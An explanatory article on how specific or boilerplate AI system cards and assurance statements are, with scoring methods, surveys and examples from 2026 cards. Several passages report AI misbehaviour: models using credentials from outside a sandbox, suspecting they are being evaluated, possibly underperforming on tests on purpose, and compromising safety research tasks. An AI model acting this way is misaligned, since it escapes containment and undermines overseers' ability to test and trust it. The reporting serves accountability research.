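# Specific and boilerplate wording in assurance statements and disclosures about AI systems

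## What makes a statement about an AI system specific?

Companies that build AI systems publish accounts of how they tested them and which risks they found. Audit firms, certification bodies and research groups that test models before release also publish conclusions about these systems. Customers, investors and regulators rely on these documents because they can rarely examine a large AI model themselves. How much they can learn varies widely, because some documents name a danger, a test and a result, while others consist mostly of boilerplate, wording that would fit any system.

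A disclosure is what a company publishes about its own AI system and the risks that system poses. An assurance statement is a published conclusion about the system, or the organisation behind it, by someone other than the developer. The same sentence can appear in both, but a different party is answerable for it in each.

### The documents and who pays for them

A newcomer will probably first encounter the system card, a document that the developer writes, pays for and publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. Shorter versions are often called model cards. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that many developers say they follow a list of sections that the researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Readers range from prospective users to regulators starting an investigation.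 Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards, though important, do not serve users or the people the systems affect.

An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims. Its report, written for the developer, policymakers and other researchers, may be a paragraph in the system card or a separate paper. Government institutes use public funds for their tests, while private evaluators rely on grants, developers' fees or both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

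An audit opinion is more formal. It is an auditor's conclusion about whether the subject of the audit meets stated criteria. The company under audit usually hires and pays the auditor, sometimes because the law requires it, and regulators, customers and investors read the opinion.

A certificate is shorter still. A certification body issues it, the applicant pays, and corporate buyers ask to see it. The best-known one for AI certifies that an organisation conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI risks. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias.

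Publicly traded companies submit securities filings. Since 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them to describe their most significant risks in the annual report, under the heading "risk factors". The company writes and pays for the filing. Investors, analysts and SEC staff read it, and judges read it if there is a lawsuit.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

In accounting, an assurance engagement is one in which an independent professional gathers evidence and states a conclusion for others to rely on. The international standard for engagements on subjects other than past financial results is ISAE 3000, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of it.

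Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party is responsible for what is being examined, and for an AI model this would normally be the developer. The practitioner is the person or firm that reaches the conclusion, and the intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report. Someone must also measure what is being examined and someone must commission the work, and these roles may go to one of the three parties or to others. The practitioner cannot commission the work or be an intended user, but the responsible party can commission it, so a developer may choose its own auditor without breaching the standard. Brown, who writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, sketches a different arrangement, in which a specialist firm does the measuring and a regulator or corporate client commissions the audit and reads it.

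The practitioner examines a subject matter, such as how a model responds to requests for help with a dangerous procedure, and judges it against criteria. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Brown argues that no one can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether selection rates across demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance. Recognised criteria of that kind are scarce for the behaviour of AI systems, so practitioners mostly develop their own for each engagement and must then show that these are suitable.

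Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. As a rule of thumb, a practitioner's direct observations are more reliable than the answers staff give when asked, and evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.

The conclusion takes one of two forms, depending on the level of assurance, or how much confidence the work supports. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. Because an inattentive reader could confuse the two, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires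 the practitioner to state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is substantially lower. A limited-assurance report also ordinarily summarizes the work in more detail, and may list procedures that the practitioner did not perform, because "nothing has come to our attention" means little unless the reader knows where the practitioner looked.

Much outside testing of AI models does not fit this scheme. An evaluator who runs a set of tasks and publishes the scores without a criterion for an acceptable score has produced findings but no conclusion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises a property, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and from an audit, which is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party to provide assurance. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, graded by how much the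 auditor must rely on the company's word. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

### The transfer test

A sentence in an AI system's report is boilerplate if it would stay true in another system's report with only the system's name changed. For example, "We conducted rigorous testing before release" would stay true in almost any report.

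SEC staff reason in much the same way. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, describe the case of Eagle Materials, a building-materials company whose 2009 annual report briefly noted that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. Rufus Decker, a branch chief at the SEC, called the note "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not readily see why the risk would be unique to the company. The note was presumably true, but it would have been just as true of most companies with a pension fund.

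NTIA compared two descriptions Meta gave of its training data. In March 2023, the model card for LLaMA gave a breakdown by source that would be false of nearly every other model: 67 per cent from CCNet (a filtered collection of web pages), 15 per cent from another web collection, 4.5 per cent from the code repository GitHub, and smaller shares from other sources, down to 2 per cent from Stack Exchange. Four months later, Meta described the training data of LLaMA 2 as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", a phrase that would be true of a great many models, and added only that it had used no data from its own products or services.

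An open refusal to give details differs from vague wording because it shows readers what is missing. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it or how its dataset was constructed. Wording like "new mix" does not show whether the company lacks the details or prefers not to publish them. NTIA listed this difficulty of telling obfuscation from unknowns among the drawbacks of irregular reporting.

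Whether a statement about an AI system is specific depends on which other system's report it is compared with. A sentence may be true of every model from one developer but no one else's, or of all language models but no image generators. The hardest test is a comparison with the most similar model, such as the same developer's previous model or a rival's model of similar size and date.

### Seven items, and a worked example

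The test is easy to pass, because one incidental detail is enough to stop a sentence from transferring. A statement needs more than that for someone to be able to act on it. Here is a typical paragraph on the risk that people use a model to make biological weapons.

> **Invented example, bland version.** We take the risk of biological misuse seriously. Before release we worked with leading experts to test our model extensively, and we put robust safeguards in place. On the basis of this work we are confident that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk.

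All of it would transfer. The next version could describe the very same work.

> **Invented example, specific version.** We asked whether K-2 helps people without laboratory training to plan the growth of a known virus. Tarn, an outside evaluator, tested the 14 March build with its safeguards switched off. Of 120 volunteers, 60 used K-2 and the internet, and 60 used only the internet. Each had eight hours to write a plan, and graders marked the plans without knowing which group had written them. Tarn could query the model freely but saw neither its weights nor its training data. In the K-2 group, 15 of 60 plans passed (25 per cent), compared with 9 of 60 (15 per cent) in the other group. The difference was 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 24. Our threshold for stricter safeguards is 20 points, and we applied them because the interval extends past it.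 Tarn did not test people with laboratory training, attempts to get round the safeguards, or the 2 April build, which we released.

| Item | Bland version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named | "Biological misuse" | Untrained people planning the growth of a known virus |
| System version | "Our model" | K-2, build of 14 March |
| Test and conditions | "Extensively" | 120 volunteers in two groups, eight hours, blind grading, safeguards off |
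| Access given | None stated | Free queries; no weights or training data |
| Result with its uncertainty | None stated | 10 points, interval from −4 to 24 |
| Judgement and threshold | "Confident"; no threshold | 20 points; stricter safeguards applied |
| What was not tested | None stated | Trained users, attacks on the safeguards, the released build |

The second version includes two uncomfortable facts: the data do not rule out an effect above the developer's own threshold, and the tested model is not the one on sale. The practical problem with the bland paragraph is that it could still be true if both facts were false.

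The system's version matters because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. The tester's level of access matters because someone who can only query the finished product may miss problems that its outputs don't reveal. Brundage and colleagues also complain that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld unfavorable results.

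Developers have one good reason to leave out details. A full account of a biological test could help someone do harm, and some developers already withhold such details for this reason. Redacting passages from a published report can address much of this risk. In the example, the developer does not name the virus, and the reader loses little as a result.

### Three ways to measure boilerplate

Nobody can apply the transfer test by hand to thousands of documents. Accounting researchers, who have worked on this problem longer than anyone in AI, automate part of the work.

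The first measure is the density of names and figures. Hope and colleagues used a program that recognises names of persons, places and organisations as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and calculated:

specificity = number of such items ÷ total number of words

In their example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two specific items, China and Microsoft, in nine words, so it scores 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. The vaguer "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has none, so it scores 0. As a check, they had accounting students score a random sample of disclosures by hand, and the students' scores correlated highly with the program's.

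The measure's list includes percentages but not plain counts, so it can score a less informative test result higher. "25 per cent of plans passed" scores 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17, while "15 of 60 plans passed" scores 0, even though it also gives the sample size.

A second approach compares texts. One common formula, cosine similarity, starts from how often each word occurs in text A and in text B:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

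Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the two texts, and the result runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). When neither text repeats a word, the formula reduces to the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. Suppose a developer wrote last year, "We tested the model for biological risks before release", and writes this year, "We tested the model for cyber risks before release". Each sentence has nine words and they share eight, so the similarity is 8 ÷ √(9 × 9) = 0.89. If this year's sentence were instead "Nine virologists tested version 2.1 for biological risks in March", it would share four of its ten words with last year's, and the similarity would be 4 ÷ √(9 × 10) = 0.42. The same formula can compare a developer's text with a competitor's.

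These two measures detect different problems. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper on US filings, treats non-specific wording and standardised wording as separate attributes, although earlier research had used both as proxies for boilerplate. Two chip designers might each write, truthfully, that one named factory in Taiwan makes their processors, and their wording would be standardised even though it is full of names. A developer that rephrases the same empty assurance every year will score low on similarity and still fail the transfer test.

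The third method is coding against a rubric. A reader takes a list such as the seven items above and marks each one as present or absent:

rubric score = items present ÷ items that apply

The specific version of the K-2 paragraph scores 7 out of 7. The bland version scores 0 or 1, depending on whether the reader counts "biological misuse" as naming a risk. Because readers can disagree on such points, careful studies use two coders and report how often they agree. Rubrics are slow to apply, but they are the only one of the three methods that can detect omissions, and researchers have used them to compare developers' system cards.

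### What specificity does not establish

Every figure in the K-2 paragraph is made up, and the paragraph still gets full marks. None of the three measures touches truth.

The measures also do not capture how important a statement is. "On 4 March 2026 three engineers in Dublin checked the login button" contains a date and a place in twelve words and scores 0.17 on the first measure, not far behind the sentence about Microsoft. A company can also be precise about the risks it chooses to discuss while leaving out the worst one. Hope and colleagues explicitly define specificity as the level of detail once a firm has decided to disclose a particular risk.

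Detail can also reassure people more than it should. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which more specific wording about the causes of a risk made investors more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. The finding is about investors and company filings, so extending it to readers of system cards is a plausible guess.

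A specific statement gives readers something to check. Hope and colleagues argue that detail makes a disclosure easier to verify after the event. If the K-2 figures were false, the evaluator could say so, or another laboratory could find out by repeating the test. A vague phrase such as "leading experts" is hard to contradict with any evidence.

### The case for standard wording

A report does not have to be written from scratch to be specific. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, told NTIA that the lack of a standard reporting framework was among the greatest barriers to AI accountability. NTIA itself argued that when one developer dwells on architecture and another on fine-tuning, a reader cannot compare the two systems or tell whether a gap reflects the system or an executive's decision. It cited the nutrition label on food as a model. The rows are always the same and only the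 numbers change, so a shopper can compare two packets in seconds.

Fixed wording also makes departures from it visible. An auditor with no objection uses the standard formula. One who finds a material but limited problem must write "except for" and describe it. If the problem is pervasive, the auditor states an adverse conclusion, and an auditor who could not get the evidence may have to decline to conclude. Experienced readers look for these departures first, and the departures stand out only because the standard formula hardly varies. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text warns that a loose variant such as "performed by reference to" the standard may mislead, because it suggests compliance without claiming it.

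Some sentences that are pure boilerplate by the transfer test are still useful. An auditor's declaration of independence, for example, reads the same in every report, but it makes the signatory answerable if it is false.

None of this requires uniform findings. ISAE 3000 prescribes the basic elements of a report, including the criteria, the level of assurance and a summary of the work, and leaves the practitioner to tailor the rest. Shared headings alone achieve little. NTIA found that model cards varied widely in breadth and depth even though many developers cited the same template. Readers learn from a standardized conclusion whether the auditor objected, but very little about the company. This is why financial auditors must now also describe key audit matters, the matters of most significance in that particular audit.

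## How specific are developers' system cards?

System cards vary so much that comparing them requires first deciding what a good one would contain. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turned the recommendations of 25 papers on how to test AI models into a template for reporting tests. They then scored 20 published reports against it, some written by developers and others by outside evaluators.

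### The Audit Cards survey

The template has nine parts. Three are principles for the whole report: evaluators should justify their methods, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. The other six are features of the particular test. A report earned 2 points for covering a part comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Part | What a report should give | Average (0 to 2) |
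|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Reasons for the methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What the tests take for granted, such as how a score relates to real-world harm | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope, goal and type of test, and when the findings go out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
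| Access | The evaluators' access to the model, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent review, contact details and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |

The overall average was 0.86, a little below "minimal". Most reports described what the evaluators tested and how, but few described the resources the evaluators had. No report scored 2 for access or integrity. Seven gave minimal information about access. Three gave minimal information about integrity, and these mostly described contracts with the people who did the tasks as a human comparison rather than with the evaluators.

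If a report doesn't detail the testers' access to the model, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers had three days with a version trained to refuse. None of the 20 reports stated what change to the model would make its findings obsolete.

Scores varied a good deal within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest score in the sample. Documents from Mistral and DeepSeek scored lowest, at 0.22. The 13 reports from developers averaged 0.80, compared with 0.98 for the seven from outside evaluators. Documents that scored well on limitations could cover different kinds of limitations. The Cohere researchers behind the Aya model discussed weaknesses in their prompts, their tools and the reproducibility of their results, while OpenAI's card from the same year dealt only with limits on what the company had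 evaluated, such as classified information.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists. One who writes such reports attributed the gaps to lack of time, or to a belief that technical detail is enough to show quality. The study covered policies from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found none that called for reporting the evaluators' access and resources.

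The survey measured how thoroughly people reported their tests, not how good the tests were. A report would earn full marks for review if its writers explained that nobody had reviewed their work. The three-point scale is coarse, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. The sample ends in early 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which developers have since replaced several times, so the 0.86 is not a score for today's cards. None of the nine parts covers what the developer decided after seeing the results.

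### Can a reader check the claims?

Another way to assess a card is to check the support for each claim. In *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahule did this for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles for AI.

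Only 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported, 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated, and about 42 per cent were in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 per cent around the main figure, calculated by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. The interval accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for the possibility that a second reader would rate the claims differently or that these 68 cards are unusual. Hugging Face hosts models from a huge range of developers, so the result probably reflects ordinary model cards more than those of the leading companies. The HELM reports are not developers' statements. An unsubstantiated claim may also be true.

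Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, also at ICML 2026, looked more directly at companies that build large general-purpose models and set a harder test. A claim passed only if someone could validate it using just the information released alongside it. Of 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model makers, 21 per cent (about 13) passed. Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and even a random sample of 61 claims would have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

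The reasons for failure are more useful than the percentage. One was ambiguous wording, the familiar problem with boilerplate. The others, incomplete test protocols and lack of access to the test setting, can affect even a claim that looks very precise. For example, a developer can report a score to one decimal place on a test that nobody outside the company can run.

Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They reported in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal test frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The researchers considered this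 common across the industry, and they credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on comparisons with other models and on contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data.

### Scores for whole companies

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the best-known measure of openness in AI. It covers much more than safety tests, scoring companies on 100 indicators that include what they disclose about training data and about how people use their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

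Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers changed the indicators and made several harder, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. But there are other signs that companies have become less forthcoming. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74 per cent in 2024, and the researchers had to compile the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

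*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses in a three-sentence footnote that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, that the team had finalised all scores before then, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. This is the kind of disclosure called for in the "integrity" part of the Audit Cards template.

Another study from the same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), used language models to collect the public documentation of 50 AI models and score its completeness, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI scored near the top, along with Microsoft and Anthropic, at about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60.

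The two projects' results probably differ because they measure different things. The Atlas measures how completely the documents cover a list of topics. The index also covers company practices, and its researchers deliberately made the criteria stricter so that a disclosure had to be useful to count. A company can therefore do well on coverage but badly on substance. The Atlas found its largest gaps in safety, with the most points lost on deceptive behaviour by models, followed by hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and child safety. This fits Mahule's finding that safety claims have the weakest support.

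### Chemical and biological weapons in the newest cards

Neither kind of score shows how a developer reasons about a particular danger. Chemical and biological weapons make a good test case because Anthropic and OpenAI both sort their models into levels of capability in this area. Each company defines its levels in its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic uses CB-1 for capabilities relating to known weapons and CB-2 for those relating to novel weapons. OpenAI's levels are High and, above it, Critical.

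The table below applies the seven items from the K-2 example to three passages from autumn 2026. The first is the paragraph on these weapons in the executive summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The second, from Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise with expert teams. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, quotes the card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The third describes a knowledge test for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model that OpenAI offers to approved biology organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results from OpenAI's document. Each column covers a single passage, and a developer may supply elsewhere in the card what the passage leaves out.

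| Item | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 exercise, quoted by Mowshowitz | GPT-Rosalind-6 test, reported by Infobae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | "synthesis of novel weapons" | Two scenarios, on bacteriophages and on rare earths | Dangerous biological knowledge |
| System version | "Claude Opus 5.5" | "Claude Mythos 5.2" | The weights of GPT-6 Astra, with fewer refusals |
| Test and conditions | "our evaluation portfolio" | Teams of experts; 16 participants per scenario; 16 hours | Questions developed with Gryphon Scientific; the most frequent of 32 answers counts |
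| Access given | Not stated | Through "specific product surfaces" | Not stated |
| Result with its uncertainty | "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" | Work that would take "15 working days" without the model; feasibility never above 3 out of 10 | 78.3 per cent, or 85.0 if refusals count as correct |
| Judgement and threshold | CB-1 "but not CB-2"; no figure | Below CB-2; no figure | High; indicative threshold of 80 per cent |
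| What was not tested | Not stated | Faults in the product may have held the teams back | The tests do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm |

All three passages name a risk and give a judgement, which makes them more specific than the K-2 paragraph. The Opus 5.5 paragraph has no figures, which is reasonable for a summary, but its description of the test, "our evaluation portfolio", would fit any model from any developer.

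To be specific, the version row has to give a model's safeguards as well as its name, because the same model can be released with different safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the same biology questions, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and got 78.3 per cent right. A reader who knew only the name of the underlying model could misjudge the score by 15 percentage points. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 are also one model with different safeguards.

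OpenAI's caveat in the bottom row would itself fail the transfer test. No set of tests fully examines a model's ability to cause harm, so the warning would be equally true in every system card. Naming an untested group or method would be more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight named tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", including one on troubleshooting virology experiments and one on how coronaviruses enter cells. None of the names refers to a chemical weapon. A test may cover more than its name shows, but a sentence on what OpenAI did and did not test in chemistry would make clear whether chemical weapons were included.

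Google DeepMind usually calls its equivalent documents model cards. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, notes that they contain much of what other developers put in a system card, including accounts of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and classifications under the company's own safety framework.

### From mixed evidence to a judgement

Test results rarely all agree, so a developer has to weigh them before deciding on safeguards. Samadi argues that the best system cards let a reader follow how a test result led to a risk classification, while weaker ones give the classification without enough of the reasoning behind it. The autumn 2026 documents contain examples of both.

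OpenAI's reasoning on GPT-Rosalind-6 is fairly easy to follow. The model's raw score of 78.3 per cent is below the indicative threshold of 80. Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0 per cent. After the same adjustment, the model exceeded the thresholds in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High. A reader who disagrees can object to a specific step, such as the 80 per cent threshold, the adjustment, or the decision to keep the classification when one of the four evaluations fell short.

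The Opus 5.5 summary gives a reason but no measurement. Anthropic writes that the model did not improve on several weaknesses the company had "considered disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1, and that these failures limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts. This is much better than a bare assertion because readers can see what would have to change, but they need an earlier card to find out what the weaknesses were.

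The Mythos 5.2 exercise produced mixed results. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The graders' and participants' estimates are also weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

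Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it. Each model looks like a modest improvement on the last, and he doubts that a series of such comparisons will catch a dangerous step in advance. The figures give some support to his doubt, since the graders' estimate rose by almost 80 per cent from one model to the next. Anthropic could fairly reply that no single number captures the ability to build a weapon and that a fixed cut-off would give a false sense of precision, but a developer can still describe in advance what combination of results would count as reaching a threshold.

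A stated number makes a claim easier to dispute. On AI research, the Opus 5.5 summary reports that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in Anthropic's work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute the company's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, though the dispute is not settled because METR's figure refers to a newer internal model. On biology, he had no stated threshold to argue from and could only ask for one.

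Anthropic also explained why it became less confident about a different risk. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The labels are vague, but readers can see from the explanation which evidence changed the assessment and in what direction.

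The risk rating for Mythos 5.2 stayed at "low", again on mixed evidence. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model, and that most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. It also voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier recent Claude models did. This weakens the first result, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict and points to other evidence, such as monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. It is hard to tell how much weight each piece of evidence carried.

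OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol says that both models meet the "High threshold for Biological and Chemical capabilities", based on "the assessment below" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That sentence alone gives no evidence, but readers can see from the assessment which tests bear on which decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests for High biological capability, the tests for Critical capability, and the assessments that are only informational. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests, with a small net gain on the Critical ones. He wonders whether the models recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case lower scores would not be reassuring. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label, though he isn't sure.

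### When the judgement is on page 71

Anthropic's June 2026 system card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. At two minutes a page, it would take more than ten hours to read. The reviewer, who goes through such cards regularly, admits to skipping parts. The next version was more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

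System cards are long partly because they are specific. They include the conditions, sample sizes and failed attempts that a researcher would need to repeat a test. This detail becomes a problem when a reader cannot find the judgement it is supposed to support.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begins with a short safety overview on page 4. It then covers the model's answers to risky prompts, resistance to attacks, performance on health questions, hallucinations, alignment and the ease of monitoring its reasoning. The preparedness section, in which OpenAI assesses the most dangerous capabilities, starts on page 71. In the GPT-6.2 card, published two months later, this assessment comes straight after the descriptions of training and internal use, so its position was evidently OpenAI's choice. Anthropic puts a summary of its main judgements on the second page of the Opus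 5.5 card.

A summary can also mislead through its tone. The Simula researchers concluded that Anthropic's June card made the model look better than the evidence did. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but the researchers thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

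The Opus 5.5 summary is more candid. Anthropic says that the model refused malicious requests in agentic tests (where it carries out a task by itself) less often than any other model the company evaluated, and that it had regressed in conversations about tracking and surveillance. It is hard to tell from a single card whether this candor will last.

A reader who skims a system card's headings might also easily mistake discussion of a danger for a test of it. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. In the card, OpenAI discusses sandboxes and avoiding destructive actions, but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should.

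Some of the reasoning is in other documents. For its judgement on misalignment, the Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report builds the argument from eight numbered claims and includes a section on its limitations. It also lists a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so anyone comparing the June and September cards has to check whether "not CB-2" still means the same thing.

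### Cards that change, and models that change after them

System cards now often have a change log, and the logs show how much can be missing when a card is first published. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. According to the log for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company credited an outside organisation, CAIS, two days after release for contributing to a CB-1 evaluation. Information about who contributed to a test is the kind that Staufer and colleagues found missing.

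On 30 October OpenAI also corrected a biology result in the GPT-6 Astra card. It lowered the score on a test run by the outside evaluator SecureBio from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because the model had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. OpenAI could make this correction only because the card named the test and gave a score.

Neither a system card written at launch nor a log of later edits to it shows whether the product itself has since changed. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a way to test for such changes. It uses 542 biology prompts, written by specialists and sorted into three levels of risk, which SecureBio now gives to a range of models at regular intervals. The organisation had already found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models tested, which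 came from ten developers, stayed fairly stable between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

### Cards drafted by software

Writing a model card by hand is slow, but developers can now use a language model to do much of the work. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a model's code and documentation, picks out relevant passages and fills in a standard template, including pages on bias, privacy and safety. The process usually takes about a minute. The software company Oracle has integrated the toolkit into its cloud service.

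NVIDIA tested the toolkit on public model repositories. With the normal documentation available, it completed 91 per cent of the fields and reached 76 per cent accuracy. When NVIDIA deleted the documentation files from the repositories of five models, leaving mainly the code, completion fell to 61 per cent and accuracy to 28 per cent.

The two accuracy figures have different denominators. The 76 per cent is the share of completed fields that were correct, while the 28 per cent is a stricter measure that covers only fields whose content NVIDIA could verify. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of measure. NVIDIA attributes the drop to the missing documentation, which is plausible because code seldom records what a model is for or how people tested it.

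Even with the better result, if both figures held for a card with 100 fields, the toolkit would complete 91 and get about 22 of those wrong. NVIDIA stresses that the toolkit marks a field "not found" when it cannot fill it with confidence, which is useful because it shows the developer what to supply. The wrong entries are more of a problem because they would look as specific as the correct ones.

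Software of this kind can only extract what somebody wrote down. If a developer never recorded why it released a model after mixed results in a biology test, the explanation will not be in the repository. The toolkit also follows central guides on what each field should contain and how to phrase it, which makes cards easier to compare but could give hundreds of models the same sentences about safety. NVIDIA's figures come from fairly short, structured cards and do not measure how well software would draft a 300-page system card.

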